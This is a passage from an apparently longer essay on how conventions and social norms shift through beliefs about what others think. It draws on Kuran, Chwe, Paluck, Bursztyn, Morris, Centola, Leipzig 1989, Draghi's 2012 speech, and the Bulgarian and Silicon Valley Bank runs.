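People can bring this state about by hiding what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Someone who hates a regime but cheers at its parades protects himself, and he also gives onlookers a reason to think the regime is popular. In a 1991 article on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran argued that such a regime can look stable until shortly before it falls. As in Granovetter's crowd, each person has a threshold for joining the opposition, and it depends partly on how much he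 dislikes the regime. Because people hide their dislike, neither the rulers nor their opponents can tell how close the country is to a revolt. In a survey Kuran cites, taken a few months after communist rule collapsed in East Germany, 76 per cent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

If Kuran is right, the people who brought down these governments already opposed them in private and needed to learn that others did too.

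### Why publicity matters

Learning something privately may not be enough to change what people expect of one another. The students in the earlier example all knew their instructor would be late, but had little reason to expect each other to leave until one of them said so aloud.

Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies and other public events help people coordinate by creating common knowledge. He found the same logic in television advertising, where companies selling goods that people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers, tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and pay more per viewer. Someone who sees an advertisement during the Super Bowl learns about the product and also learns that much of the country has just seen it.

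A 2013 experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a community of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico, compared private and public delivery of the same message, a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who becomes violent. The scriptwriters presented its moral, that beating women is wrong, as something the citizens of Quialana believe. A loudspeaker on the town hall played the programme once, but hills kept the sound from reaching part of the town. There, the researcher gave some households a CD to play at home and encouraged them to think that they might be the only ones to receive it. Within the loudspeaker's range, some households were invited to listen together at a meeting. Only about a quarter of them sent anyone, but the others knew about the meeting and many listened from home.

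Over the next few days, interviewers questioned 340 people. Compared with people in the CD households, those in the invited households scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on a question about whether the community saw violence against women as a serious problem. They were also 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. Hearing the CD had no detectable effect compared with hearing nothing. Access to the loudspeaker depended on the hills and was not randomized, so the two parts of the town may have differed in other ways. They were similar in the household characteristics the researcher could check.

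The invited households also became somewhat more willing to say that violence was a problem, so their own opinions may have changed too. But the CD carried the same words, including the claim about what the town believed, and hearing them in private seems to have had no effect. By the same logic, a message that a chatbot delivers in millions of private conversations would resemble the CD more than the loudspeaker, unless users knew that others were hearing it too.

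### Changed norms, unchanged opinions

Radio encouraged the Rwandan genocide in 1994. Ten years later, the non-governmental organisation LaBenevolencija used it to promote reconciliation, with a soap opera in which a young couple from two hostile communities start a youth coalition for peace. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) randomly assigned six communities to listen to this programme for a year and six similar ones to listen to a soap opera about health. The 40 participants in each community heard the episodes as a group.

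At the end of the year, the reconciliation listeners were no closer than the health listeners to the programme's messages about what causes violence, whether bystanders share the blame or whether people recover from trauma. But they were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own group. Paluck estimates that someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of saying they would give this advice had about a 40 per cent chance after a year of the programme.

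They also behaved differently. Paluck's team gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes, then noted how people decided to share them. Someone usually proposed giving everything to the local authority. The researchers counted one dissenting opinion across the six health groups and seven across the six reconciliation groups.

It is less clear that the programme changed second-order beliefs in particular. Most of the statements Paluck classed as norms were about what people should do, so a listener could agree with them as a personal opinion. The statement most plainly about other people was "There is mistrust in my community", and the two groups responded to it similarly.

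Margaret Tankard and Paluck found a cleaner separation in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in June 2015 that same-sex couples had a right to marry. They surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the decision. After it, people thought that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage than they had thought before, but their own attitudes stayed the same. (In a separate experiment, presenting a favourable ruling as likely moved both.)

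The judges had not polled anyone, so their ruling was weak evidence of what the public thought. People also seem to infer public opinion from laws. *Social norm change* (Andrighetto, Gavrilets and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which Americans who learned that their state had passed a renewable energy mandate thought that more of its residents supported one. The effect depended on what the researchers told them about whether the government represented the will of the people. An institution can therefore change second-order beliefs just by acting, if people think it represents the public.

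The best evidence that people then behave differently comes from Saudi Arabia. Bursztyn and colleagues gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed. The researchers told a random half the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who weren't told the number, 23 per cent chose the service. Being told raised the share by 9 percentage points, and the increase came from men who had underestimated the others.

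Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men. More of the informed men's wives had also had interviews, but the study was too small to show whether more of them had found work. In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between telephone interviewing at home and better-paid interviewing in shopping malls. When the company first told women that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home, 33 per cent chose the malls, compared with 18 per cent of the women who were not told.

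These men knew, on average, half of the other men in the room, so they had ample opportunity to learn what their neighbours thought. But in a separate national survey, many men said that they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those men had the largest misperceptions. The size of a hidden majority may also depend on the question asked. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, based on a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women working, but reports markedly different patterns for questions about how their work affects the family.

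### When the hidden view is a hostile one

The same process can weaken norms that protect people. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied whether Donald Trump's rise made Americans more willing to express xenophobic views in public. In the two weeks before the 2016 election, they surveyed people in states that Trump seemed almost certain to win. They offered participants money to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration group (Dangerous Speech Project, *New Evidence on Elections and Norm Change*).

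People were significantly less likely to accept if they expected the surveyor to see their decision than if they thought it was anonymous. According to Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin's 2017 working paper, this gap disappeared both when the researchers led participants to think Trump was more popular and after he won. A second experiment suggests why. Participants judged a person less harshly for publicly expressing a political view they disagreed with if most people around him held it, but this did not make them more lenient if he held the view privately. They may have thought that he spoke up only to go along with his neighbours.

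Trump did win, but his voters had many reasons for choosing him, so someone who took his victory as proof that most of his neighbours disliked immigrants may have been wrong. A true report can therefore leave people with a false belief about what others think, and a source that wanted to create such a belief might not have to lie. Still, the people who changed their behaviour seem to have been hostile to immigrants already, since they were willing to act on that view in private.

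### Propaganda as a show of strength

Rulers can use people's beliefs about one another to keep opponents from finding each other. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that propaganda can work even if it convinces nobody that the government is good. Only a strong government can afford to fill the schools and airwaves with its slogans, so people who find the slogans ridiculous can still conclude that resistance is hopeless. In survey data from China, Huang found that people who knew the government's propaganda better were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong enough to keep order and less willing to take part in dissent.

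The finding is a correlation, and the people who knew the propaganda best may have differed from others in ways that made them cautious. Huang's theory also implies that an outsider with a large audience but no police would struggle to achieve the same effect, because the display impresses people by being something a weaker government could not afford. The display protects an existing equilibrium by making the government's overthrow less likely. That is no comfort to people living under that government, but it supports the optimistic view that conventions are hard to flip.

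### Attacks on common knowledge

Farrell and Schneier (2018), in *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, turn this point about autocracies into a theory of how false information can damage democracies. They distinguish common political knowledge, on which people broadly agree, from contested political knowledge, on which they don't. (They use "common knowledge" more loosely than game theorists do, without requiring everyone to know that everyone knows.) A stable autocracy needs people to agree about who is in charge and to be unsure who else might have support. For example, Tunisia's government made everyone support it publicly, so people could not tell how many others hated it. Farrell and Schneier write in their essay *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018) that the government did not pay attention soon enough to Facebook, where Tunisians could complain about their rulers and, once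 a protest had begun, organise mass demonstrations.

In a democracy, people argue about who should govern, but they need to agree on how elections work and on who the parties are. Farrell and Schneier therefore think a flood of false or confusing claims can make an autocracy more secure and a democracy less so. An attacker can weaken a democracy just by making people doubt an existing convention, without establishing a new one.

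Farrell and Schneier's main example in *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks* is trust in election results. A losing candidate concedes partly because he expects officials, judges and most of his own party to accept the count. An official he asks to reject it will also wonder how many colleagues would join her. An attacker might not persuade either of them that the loser really won, but if both came to think that nobody else trusted the count, accepting it would no longer seem the obvious thing to do. Farrell and Schneier therefore advise policymakers to consider what the public believes about voting systems as well as how to strengthen them, since even a perfectly accurate voting machine cannot settle an election if the losing side is sure that everyone thinks the machine is rigged.

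Farrell and Schneier offer a theory rather than measurements, and the 2020 American presidential election tested it severely. For weeks, Trump told the country that he had won, and polls found that most Republicans doubted that Joe Biden's victory was legitimate. A mob of Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. But state officials of both parties certified the results, judges rejected nearly all of the lawsuits, and Biden took office on schedule. The officials and judges could examine the evidence themselves, and they could expect most of their colleagues to follow the law. One such election doesn't show that the convention would survive several in a row, especially if candidates who had disputed the last result ran the next count.

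### Whether an invented majority would work

An optimist can reply that most of these signals were true. The Saudi men learned their neighbours' real answers, the Supreme Court had ruled, and Trump had won. The Preference Poll that flipped five groups in the colour experiment also counted real votes. Where behaviour changed, the signal mostly freed people to break a norm they already wanted to break. Paluck makes a similar point about her own results, suggesting that campaigns may work best when they reinforce ideas that are already gaining support in a culture.

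A model by the economist George Akerlof, reviewed in *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024), helps to explain why it matters whether private beliefs change too. In the model, a person who breaks a norm gains something material but loses reputation in proportion to the share of people who believe in the norm. If he believes in it himself, he also feels uncomfortable. Suppose breaking the norm gains him 5 points, the discomfort takes away 3, and the loss of reputation takes away 10 times the share of people he thinks believe in the norm. A person who doesn't believe in the norm will break it if he thinks fewer than 50 per cent of people believe in it, but a believer will break it only if he thinks fewer than 20 per cent do.

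Suppose that 30 per cent of people believe in the norm but everyone thinks that 70 per cent do. Nobody breaks it. If a true report corrects their mistake, the 70 per cent who never believed in the norm will start to break it. Now suppose that 90 per cent believe in the norm, and a source convinces everyone that only 30 per cent do. Only the 10 per cent who already disliked the norm will start to break it. To get the rest to break it, the source would have to make them think that fewer than one person in five shares a belief that they hold themselves and probably hear from most of their friends. If the discomfort took away 5 points or more, no claim about other people would get them to break the norm.

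The 10 per cent could still start a slower change if others saw them breaking the norm and concluded that the report was right. The protection also covers only norms that people believe in for their own sake. A shopkeeper who likes cash will give it up if he thinks his customers have, and a depositor who trusts her bank may join a run on it if she expects others to withdraw their money. Gavrilets and colleagues, who looked at many models besides Akerlof's, conclude that norms can be "highly susceptible to manipulation".

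There is little direct evidence on whether an invented majority can overturn a convention that people value. Among the Saudi men, 65 had opposed women working outside the home. Hearing how many other men supported it raised the share of these opponents who chose the job service from 11 to 22 per cent, but with so few men this could be chance. If the effect was real, some of them may have gone against their own opinion to match what they thought others believed. The Mexican scriptwriters came closer to inventing a majority, since they announced what the citizens of Quialana believed without having counted. But nobody had asked the townspeople for their private opinions beforehand, and most of them may have agreed already.

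Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, gave 5,201 women in rural Kyrgyzstan an expert's estimate of how many people there wanted women to be more politically active. Some women heard 1 in 10 and others heard 7 in 10. Both estimates came from real experts, but at least one must have been badly wrong. Although the estimates were 60 percentage points apart, the two groups' beliefs ended up only about 5 points apart, and this difference had no effect on whether the women went to a community meeting.

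The researchers also told some of the women that other people in the community were receiving the same information. This widened the gap in attendance between the two groups by 3 percentage points, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.098). Women who had heard the low figure became 3.6 points less likely to attend, while those who had heard the high figure did not become more likely to attend. In a follow-up about imaginary villages, women asked to imagine that they opposed female activism were more willing to punish it if the village opposed it too. Women in the main experiment may therefore have stayed away because they feared how others would react.

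A misleading figure can thus change what people do, at least when they think others have heard it, but here it only discouraged them, and only slightly. That could still matter for conventions that depend on people making an effort, such as reporting a bribe or objecting when an official breaks the rules. Discouraging a few of the people who make that effort would be easier than getting everyone else to adopt a new convention.

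False popularity can have larger effects where people have no settled habits. In 2008, the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts reported an experiment with 12,207 people who could download songs by unknown bands. The researchers inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs, which the charts had placed near the bottom, recovered in the long run. Established conventions should be harder to move, since their followers already know what they like and what other people usually do. Similarly, Andrighetto and colleagues describe a study by Kuang and Bicchieri in which the type of language used to express a norm affected behaviour mainly when the norm was weak.

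The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that a false majority can make people deny what they can see. He asked groups which of three lines matched another in length, after instructing everyone but one participant to give the same wrong answer. The participant went along with them about a third of the time, but much less often if even one other person gave the right answer. A source that invents a majority may therefore fail to persuade anyone who has even one friend willing to contradict it.

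## Face-to-face networks as a check on a central source

In Asch's experiment, one dissenter was often enough to stop people denying what they saw. Outside the laboratory, most people can consult many others. Someone who hears on the radio that 60 per cent of the town has given up cash can look at what his family, colleagues and neighbours are doing. Suppose he checks ten people and finds them all still using cash. If the report were true and the ten were a random sample of the town, the chance of this would be 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in ten thousand. He should therefore doubt the report even if he usually trusts the station.

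But nobody's contacts are a random sample. If the ten belong to three circles, and everyone in a circle does the same thing, he has in effect made only three observations. The chance of finding only cash users is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about one in sixteen. The optimistic argument's fifth premise is that people learn what others will do mainly from those they deal with. Learning this way offers the most protection when those contacts move in different circles.

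### Two-step flow

Someone who hears a report about what people will do tomorrow can't check it by observation yet, so he has to ask others. Researchers have studied such conversations since the 1940s. In *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld reported on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They argued that ideas often follow a "two-step flow", passing from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject more closely than others do, and from them to the people they know. The opinion leaders were mostly ordinary women whose friends and relatives took their advice. If ideas usually travel this way, a broadcaster's message has to pass through a great many local intermediaries, any of whom may reject or change it.

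The Decatur study gives this only partial support. Todd Gitlin pointed out in his 1978 critique that 58 per cent of the changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the women could remember. So the media may often have reached them directly.

James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested the effect of conversation in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read one of two versions of an article about a proposal to limit spending on American election campaigns. One version presented it as a question of free speech, and the other as a question of the power of special interests. Opinions differed by version among people who didn't discuss the article, and about as much among people who discussed it with others who had read the same version. The difference disappeared in groups that mixed readers of the two versions.

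Conversation therefore weakened the article's influence only when someone in the group had read something else. If everyone in a town listens to one station, every conversation is like those in the groups where everyone had read the same article, unless people can draw on their own experience. They can do that for traffic, but usually not for how much strangers trust the courts.

### Groups that the outside world cannot tip

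Contacts matter in another way if a person mainly wants to match them rather than the whole population. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) worked out when a practice can spread from a few people through a network in which everyone switches once a large enough share of their contacts has.

Suppose people switch to a new convention only once 40 per cent of their contacts have. The convention then cannot spread from outside into a group whose members each have more than 60 per cent of their contacts inside it. If each member has ten contacts, seven of them in the group, then even after everyone outside has switched, only 30 per cent of each member's contacts have, so the whole group keeps the old convention.

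Every member has to meet this condition, because one who doesn't can set off a chain of switching through the group. If a member has only five contacts inside, he will switch when the outsiders do, because half of his contacts have switched. A friend of his with seven contacts inside then sees four people using the new convention, the three outsiders and him, so she switches too.

Morris also proved that if people need more than half of their contacts to switch first, a practice that starts with a small group cannot take over a very large population, whatever the network's shape. This is because each new convert reduces the number of ties between people who have switched and people who haven't. Suppose the first adopters have 40 such ties, and everyone has ten contacts and needs six of them to switch first. Each new convert removes at least six ties from the count, because those contacts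 had already switched, and adds at most four. The count falls by at least two with each convert, so after at most 20 converts no ties are left through which the practice could spread.

A convention worse than the old one has a threshold above one half, so a central source couldn't impose it by persuading a small group and relying on everyone else to imitate them.

### A source that reaches inside the group

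A broadcaster can speak to every member of a group at once, so it doesn't have to enter the group from outside. Suppose it persuades a random share of the population to adopt the new convention whatever others do. Everyone else switches once four of their ten contacts have. The table compares two populations. In one, ties are random, so a person's contacts rarely know one another. In the other, people deal only with the other members of a closed circle of eleven.

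| Share persuaded by the broadcaster | Final share, random ties | Final share, closed circles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 12% | about 11% |
| 20% | nearly everyone | about 30% |
| 30% | nearly everyone | about 55% |

When the broadcaster persuades 20 per cent of the population, about one in eight of the remaining people has, by chance, four persuaded contacts and is converted too. With random ties, these new converts push others past the threshold, and the change spreads through the whole population. With closed circles, the change can't spread from one circle to another, and only about one circle in six starts with the four converts needed for the change to spread within it.

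Closed circles therefore give considerable protection even against a source that everyone can hear. At 10 per cent, however, the two populations hardly differ, because the broadcaster has recruited too few people to set off a cascade in either. If one source persuades as few people as the campaign experiments suggest, the third premise accounts for most of the protection, and the shape of the network matters only when a source is unusually persuasive.

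Most real networks lie between these two. A person's friends know some of each other and also know people he doesn't, and this overlap can help a change to spread. In a very large town laid out as a grid, where everyone deals with four neighbours and switches once two of them have, a square block of adopters can't grow by itself, because each person beside it has only one neighbour in it. But if someone beside the block also has a scattered adopter for a neighbour, he has two and switches. The person next to him then has two as well, and the change spreads along the whole side of the block. Lee and Valentinyi proved in *Interactive contagion* (2000) that on such a grid, scattered adopters are enough for the risk-dominant action to take over a sufficiently large population. A broadcaster that convinces a few people in every district creates these scattered adopters.

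*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates a committed minority whose members randomly swap places with their neighbours, while everyone else copies what most people around them have been doing. In many versions of the model, the whole population eventually adopted the minority's convention. This is partly because the model assumes that the minority never gives up and that nobody is committed to the old convention, so the minority can keep trying until its convention wins completely, which has to happen only once. The time this takes is more informative than the fact that it happens. It fell sharply when the minority moved more and rose when people had longer memories.

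A source may also succeed in some groups and fail in others. Morris showed that two conventions can coexist in many networks, each within groups whose members deal mostly with one another. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, found that the number of such partly coordinated states can grow exponentially with the size of the population, and that people who adjust step by step can get stuck in one of them. Different payment methods could coexist this way, but different rules of the road could not, because drivers from different groups meet at speed.

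### Why one contact is often not enough

A rumour, like a cold, can spread through a single contact. But Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that people often want several contacts to confirm a new behaviour before they adopt it, especially if it is risky, unfamiliar or useful only when others join in. They called this complex contagion.

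The difference matters most for ties between people who have no friends in common. These ties spread news quickly. Morris mentions an estimate by the psychologist Stanley Milgram that an American in the 1960s knew about 500 people. If no one's acquaintances overlapped, a rumour could reach 125 million people in three steps, more than half of the country at the time. But a commuter who is the only link between two villages can bring news of a custom without the custom spreading, because a villager who needs to see two people follow it before adopting it has seen only one.

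Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested this on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. He gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and ran six pairs of networks. In one network of each pair, a person's buddies were often also one another's buddies. In the other, he rewired the ties at random. He had one member of each network send invitations to join a health forum that nobody outside the study could see. Whenever someone joined, their buddies got an email invitation.

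After three weeks, an average of 54 per cent of people in the clustered networks had joined the forum, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones. The forum also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after one, and a third invitation increased the likelihood by a smaller amount. Fewer than 15 per cent of those who joined after one invitation came back to the forum, compared with more than 30 per cent of those who had received two and about 40 per cent of those who had received three.

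This supports the fifth premise in one respect. A single message recruited fewer people than messages from several contacts, and those it recruited were less likely to stay. Centola expected people to need even more confirmation when a behaviour is costly or goes against existing norms. Joining the forum was free, did not go against existing norms, and did not require anyone to give up an old forum.

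The experiment also shows that clustering can help change spread as well as hinder it. The overlapping ties that let people check a claim with several friends also gave them the repeated encouragement they needed to change. Whether a tightly knit network resists a source or helps it depends on what the first few members do.

### When contacts repeat the source

People who never watch a channel can still hear its message from those who do. Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2017), in *No Need to Watch*, tested this for partisan television. They showed some participants clips about the Keystone XL oil pipeline and had them discuss it with people who had not seen any. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, talking with viewers might affect opinions more than watching the programme. The outcome depended on whether a group's members all supported the same party.

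This is two-step flow working in the source's favour. The experiments on individual voters largely left out this effect of talk, among others. Druckman also worked on the campaign-spending experiment, and the two results are compatible, because talk weakened a message when people brought different information to the conversation and otherwise strengthened it.

Contacts who all repeat one source are together little more reliable than that source alone. Suppose each of five friends misjudges one rumour in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about the same rumour only once in 3,125. If they all rely on one station that is wrong one time in five, they will all be wrong that often.

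A central source can influence what friends say more easily than what they do. A man whose colleagues all repeat a report that cash is finished can still notice them paying for lunch with it. This protection ends once they act on the report and stop using cash, because he then has a real reason to do the same. Talking about a report also lets colleagues learn that the others have heard it, whereas the people who received the soap opera on CD in Quialana had no way of knowing who else had heard it. If each colleague already suspected that a change was coming, the conversation could make them more confident of it.

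### Leipzig in 1989

The strongest case against treating networks as a brake is East Germany, where the government controlled the newspapers and domestic broadcasting. From September 1989, people in Leipzig gathered on Monday evenings after prayers for peace at the Nikolai Church. On 6 October, the local party newspaper printed a letter in which a militia commander threatened to stop the protests, with weapons if necessary. Three days later, about 70,000 people marched, and within a month the crowds had grown to several hundred thousand.

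Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern surveyed about 1,300 Leipzig residents in 1990 to find out who had taken part in the protests. In *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (1993), they concluded that networks of friends were the most important means of drawing people in, and that opposition groups did little to mobilise them. Nobody needed to issue a call, because people knew where the earlier protests had taken place and could expect others to be there the next Monday. Friends who were critical of the regime could also tell each other so at little risk, which revealed some of the opposition that people hid in public.

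The survey has two weaknesses. It took place a year after the event, when having marched had become something to be proud of. People who disliked the regime also tended to choose like-minded friends, so some of the apparent influence of friends may only reflect how people chose them.

Susanne Lohmann's 1994 article, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, explained the growth of the crowds by what people concluded from the number of marchers and who they were. An onlooker would have learned little about the country from a march of known radicals, but a march of ordinary-looking people risking arrest suggested that discontent was widespread. Each larger turnout made joining the next one seem safer and more worthwhile. The government could call the marchers hooligans in its newspapers, but thousands of Leipzigers had seen the marchers themselves or knew one of them.

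Most East Germans could watch West German television, which might have helped the protests spread. In a 2011 study, the political scientist Holger Kern compared counties with and without reception, which was poorest around Dresden. He found no evidence that the protests spread faster or further where people could watch it. People in the other counties may have heard the same news by radio or from relatives, so the comparison can't rule out every effect of Western media, but it makes it hard to argue that seeing the protests on television was essential to their spread.

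Leipzig supports the fifth premise, since people gave more weight to their friends and to the crowd than to the official press. But it doesn't support the argument's conclusion. Learning from one another helped to overturn the convention of obedience because many people already wanted to stop obeying. Friends and neighbours can confirm a true report that everyone is ready to change, as well as correct a false one.

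### Whether people are seeing less of each other

If the check depends on personal contact, it may weaken as people spend less time together. The American Time Use Survey asks thousands of people each year how they spent one day. Using its data, Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie (2023) found that the average time spent alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019. Time with friends in person fell from about 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, though part of that fall was due to the pandemic. *The Anti-Social Century* (2025), by the journalist Derek Thompson, reports from the same survey that in 2023, after the lockdowns had ended, Americans still spent over 20 per cent less time socialising in person than twenty years earlier. Among people under 25, the drop was more than 35 per cent.

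The decline in contact is therefore real, and it began before the pandemic. The decline is weaker evidence that people have become less able to check a central source, because the survey measures minutes of contact, and a person may need only a few brief encounters to learn whether a convention still holds. A shopper who sees his friends half as often still sees what the people ahead of him in the queue pay with. The survey also doesn't show what people talk about, or whether their friends get their news from the same source.

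Losing face-to-face contact could affect some conventions more than others. If people drop casual acquaintances but keep their closest friends, a larger share of their contacts will be inside one group. By Morris's reasoning, that would make the group harder to tip from outside. It would also leave fewer people in the group who had heard something different, and in the campaign-spending experiment, conversation worked as a check because of such people. Conventions that people can see in any street would lose little protection, while those that depend on what people privately think of an institution would lose more, especially if the missing conversations were replaced by a feed or by a chatbot that everyone else also uses.

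## Cases in which one announcement moved an equilibrium

In the best-known cases where a brief announcement seems to have moved an equilibrium, either people had to decide within hours or the speaker had unusual power over the outcome. Asking friends and neighbours about an announcement takes time, and it offers little protection if the speaker can make the announcement come true.

### Draghi and the euro

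In July 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy would default on their debts or leave the euro. Such a fear can be self-fulfilling. Suppose investors can earn 2 per cent on a safe bond and would lose everything if Spain defaulted. They will lend to Spain at 2 per cent if they are sure it will repay them, but they will want about 7.4 per cent if they think there is a 5 per cent chance of default, because 0.95 × 1.074 is about 1.02. A government that has to pay this much interest is more likely to run out of money, so each investor has a reason to fear default if the others do.

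On 26 July 2012, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told a conference in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012) reported that Spain's ten-year borrowing rate fell back to 7 per cent after reaching a record 7.6 per cent. By the end of the year it was a little over 5 per cent. In September the ECB announced a programme to buy government bonds with no fixed limit, but it never bought any through the programme.

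Draghi's words had this effect because he spoke for the ECB, which can create euros. Investors betting that Spain would run out of lenders now faced a lender that couldn't run out of money. Draghi also said that high government borrowing costs came within the ECB's mandate if they hampered its monetary policy, according to Daily Maverick's *Mario Draghi sends strong signal that ECB will act* (2012). Investors could therefore expect the bank to treat intervention as part of its job.

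Between 2010 and Mario Draghi's speech in July 2012, the ECB spent over €200 billion on the bonds of troubled countries through a programme it described as limited and temporary, yet Spain's borrowing costs still reached a record. The promise of unlimited purchases then did more to lower those costs than the actual purchases had. This suggests that expectations mattered a great deal, although Morris and Yildiz doubt that the speech worked by creating common knowledge. But those expectations were about how the ECB would change the payoffs. The speech also helped to preserve an arrangement that most governments and investors wanted to keep, so it is weak evidence that announcements can overturn established ones.

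### Why bank runs start easily

Suppose a hundred people have each deposited $1 in a bank. Its loans and bonds will bring in $105 if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only two thirds of that if it sells them immediately. If 40 people withdraw early, the bank has to raise $40 by selling assets that would have brought in $60. That leaves $45 for the other 60 people, or $0.75 each. The bank can pay everyone in full only if no more than ten people withdraw early.

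The tipping threshold is therefore about 10 per cent, compared with one half for the side of the road. Moving first also costs little, whereas the first person to choose green in the colour experiment was heavily penalised. A depositor who withdraws needlessly might lose 0.02 in interest, while one who stays when 40 others withdraw loses 0.25. By the earlier formula for unequal losses, a depositor should withdraw if he thinks such a run is more than about 7 per cent likely (0.02 / 0.27), so he can be right to act on a rumour he thinks is almost certainly false.

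Seeing what others do usually protects a convention against a false report, but in a bank run it can have the opposite effect. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021) models an attack that succeeds if the share of people who join it exceeds the strength of its target, such as a bank's reserves. If people have only their own imperfect estimates of the bank's strength, there is one equilibrium, in which the bank's strength determines whether it fails. If they can also see fairly accurately how many others are queueing, the same bank may either survive or fail. This is because a longer queue attracts more people, and even those who come only to check for a run add to the crowd that others see.

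### Bulgaria in June 2014

Bulgaria had two bank runs within about a week. The first was on its fourth-largest bank, Corporate Commercial Bank (KTB), after media reports of suspect dealings, according to DW's *Bulgaria's banks defended* (2014). On 20 June KTB told the central bank it had run out of liquid funds, and the central bank took control of it two days later.

*A spam newsletter caused a bank run in Bulgaria*, published by the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, describes a "bulletin" that spread by text message, email and Facebook. The bulletin claimed that the bank KTB was short of funds, that the state's deposit guarantee fund was too small, that banks could go bankrupt and that the currency could lose its fixed rate to the euro. Many Bulgarians still remembered living through all of this in a crisis in 1997.

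On 27 June 2014, depositors withdrew 788 million leva from First Investment Bank, Bulgaria's third-largest bank, which was over a tenth of its deposits. The European Commission's *State aid SA.39854 (2014/N)* (2014) attributed the withdrawals mainly to "a surge of speculative information". The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian bank under assault in smear campaign issues assurances* (2014) reported that the bank and the central bank both issued reassurances that day. A client of the bank, filmed three days later in Reuters' *Bulgarian depositors withdraw savings as crisis simmers* (2014), described a herd effect and said there were no real grounds for panic.

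Whoever sent the messages had no power over First Investment Bank, and its depositors would have been better off if they had all left their money there. This makes the case harder to explain by the optimistic claim than Draghi's speech. But depositors also had some reason to suspect that First Investment Bank had problems similar to KTB's, because KTB had just collapsed and First Investment Bank was the only other large bank with Bulgarian owners. The bulletin was also partly right, since KTB did run out of funds and lost its licence for insolvency in November. As in Szegőfi's experiments, believable claims may have made the others more convincing.

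It is also unclear who was responsible. The police arrested six people and the central bank blamed an organised attack, but its spokeswoman could not tell DW who was behind it or why. Bruegel reports several competing explanations, including a feud between KTB's main owner and a media magnate. The authorities also had an interest in blaming outsiders for a crisis in banks they supervised.

First Investment Bank survived the run, in which it paid out 1.42 billion leva between 20 June and 3 July, about 19 per cent of what its customers had held at the end of 2013. The European Commission thought that the bank could not have withstood this with fewer liquid assets. On 29 June the state deposited 1.2 billion leva with the bank, and analysts at the Nordic bank Nordea thought that a larger credit line, which the Commission approved that weekend, ended the runs. The bank did not expect its deposits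 to recover fully until 2016. But Bulgarians kept using banks, and much of the money seems to have gone to foreign-owned ones.

### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mainly served American technology companies and their investors. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities, at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and needed new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March. Together these sums were about 85 per cent of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

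The chairman of a congressional committee called the run on Silicon Valley Bank the first bank run fuelled by Twitter. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that the Twitter conversation began with investors using the bank's stock-market symbol. Founders and others in the start-up world joined in later, and apparent depositors openly discussed withdrawing their money. In their 2025 revision, Cookson and colleagues report that banks often discussed on Twitter beforehand lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run. The risk of a run increased with the amount of attention, particularly when many people retweeted the posts, but not with negative tweets. This fits the idea that depositors cared less about what a tweet claimed than about how many others were reading it.

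However, share prices are only a rough guide to withdrawals. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential records of payments between banks to identify runs, which they defined as daily net outflows more than five standard deviations above normal. They found runs at 22 of the 663 banks they studied. Of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20 per cent, only nine had a run.

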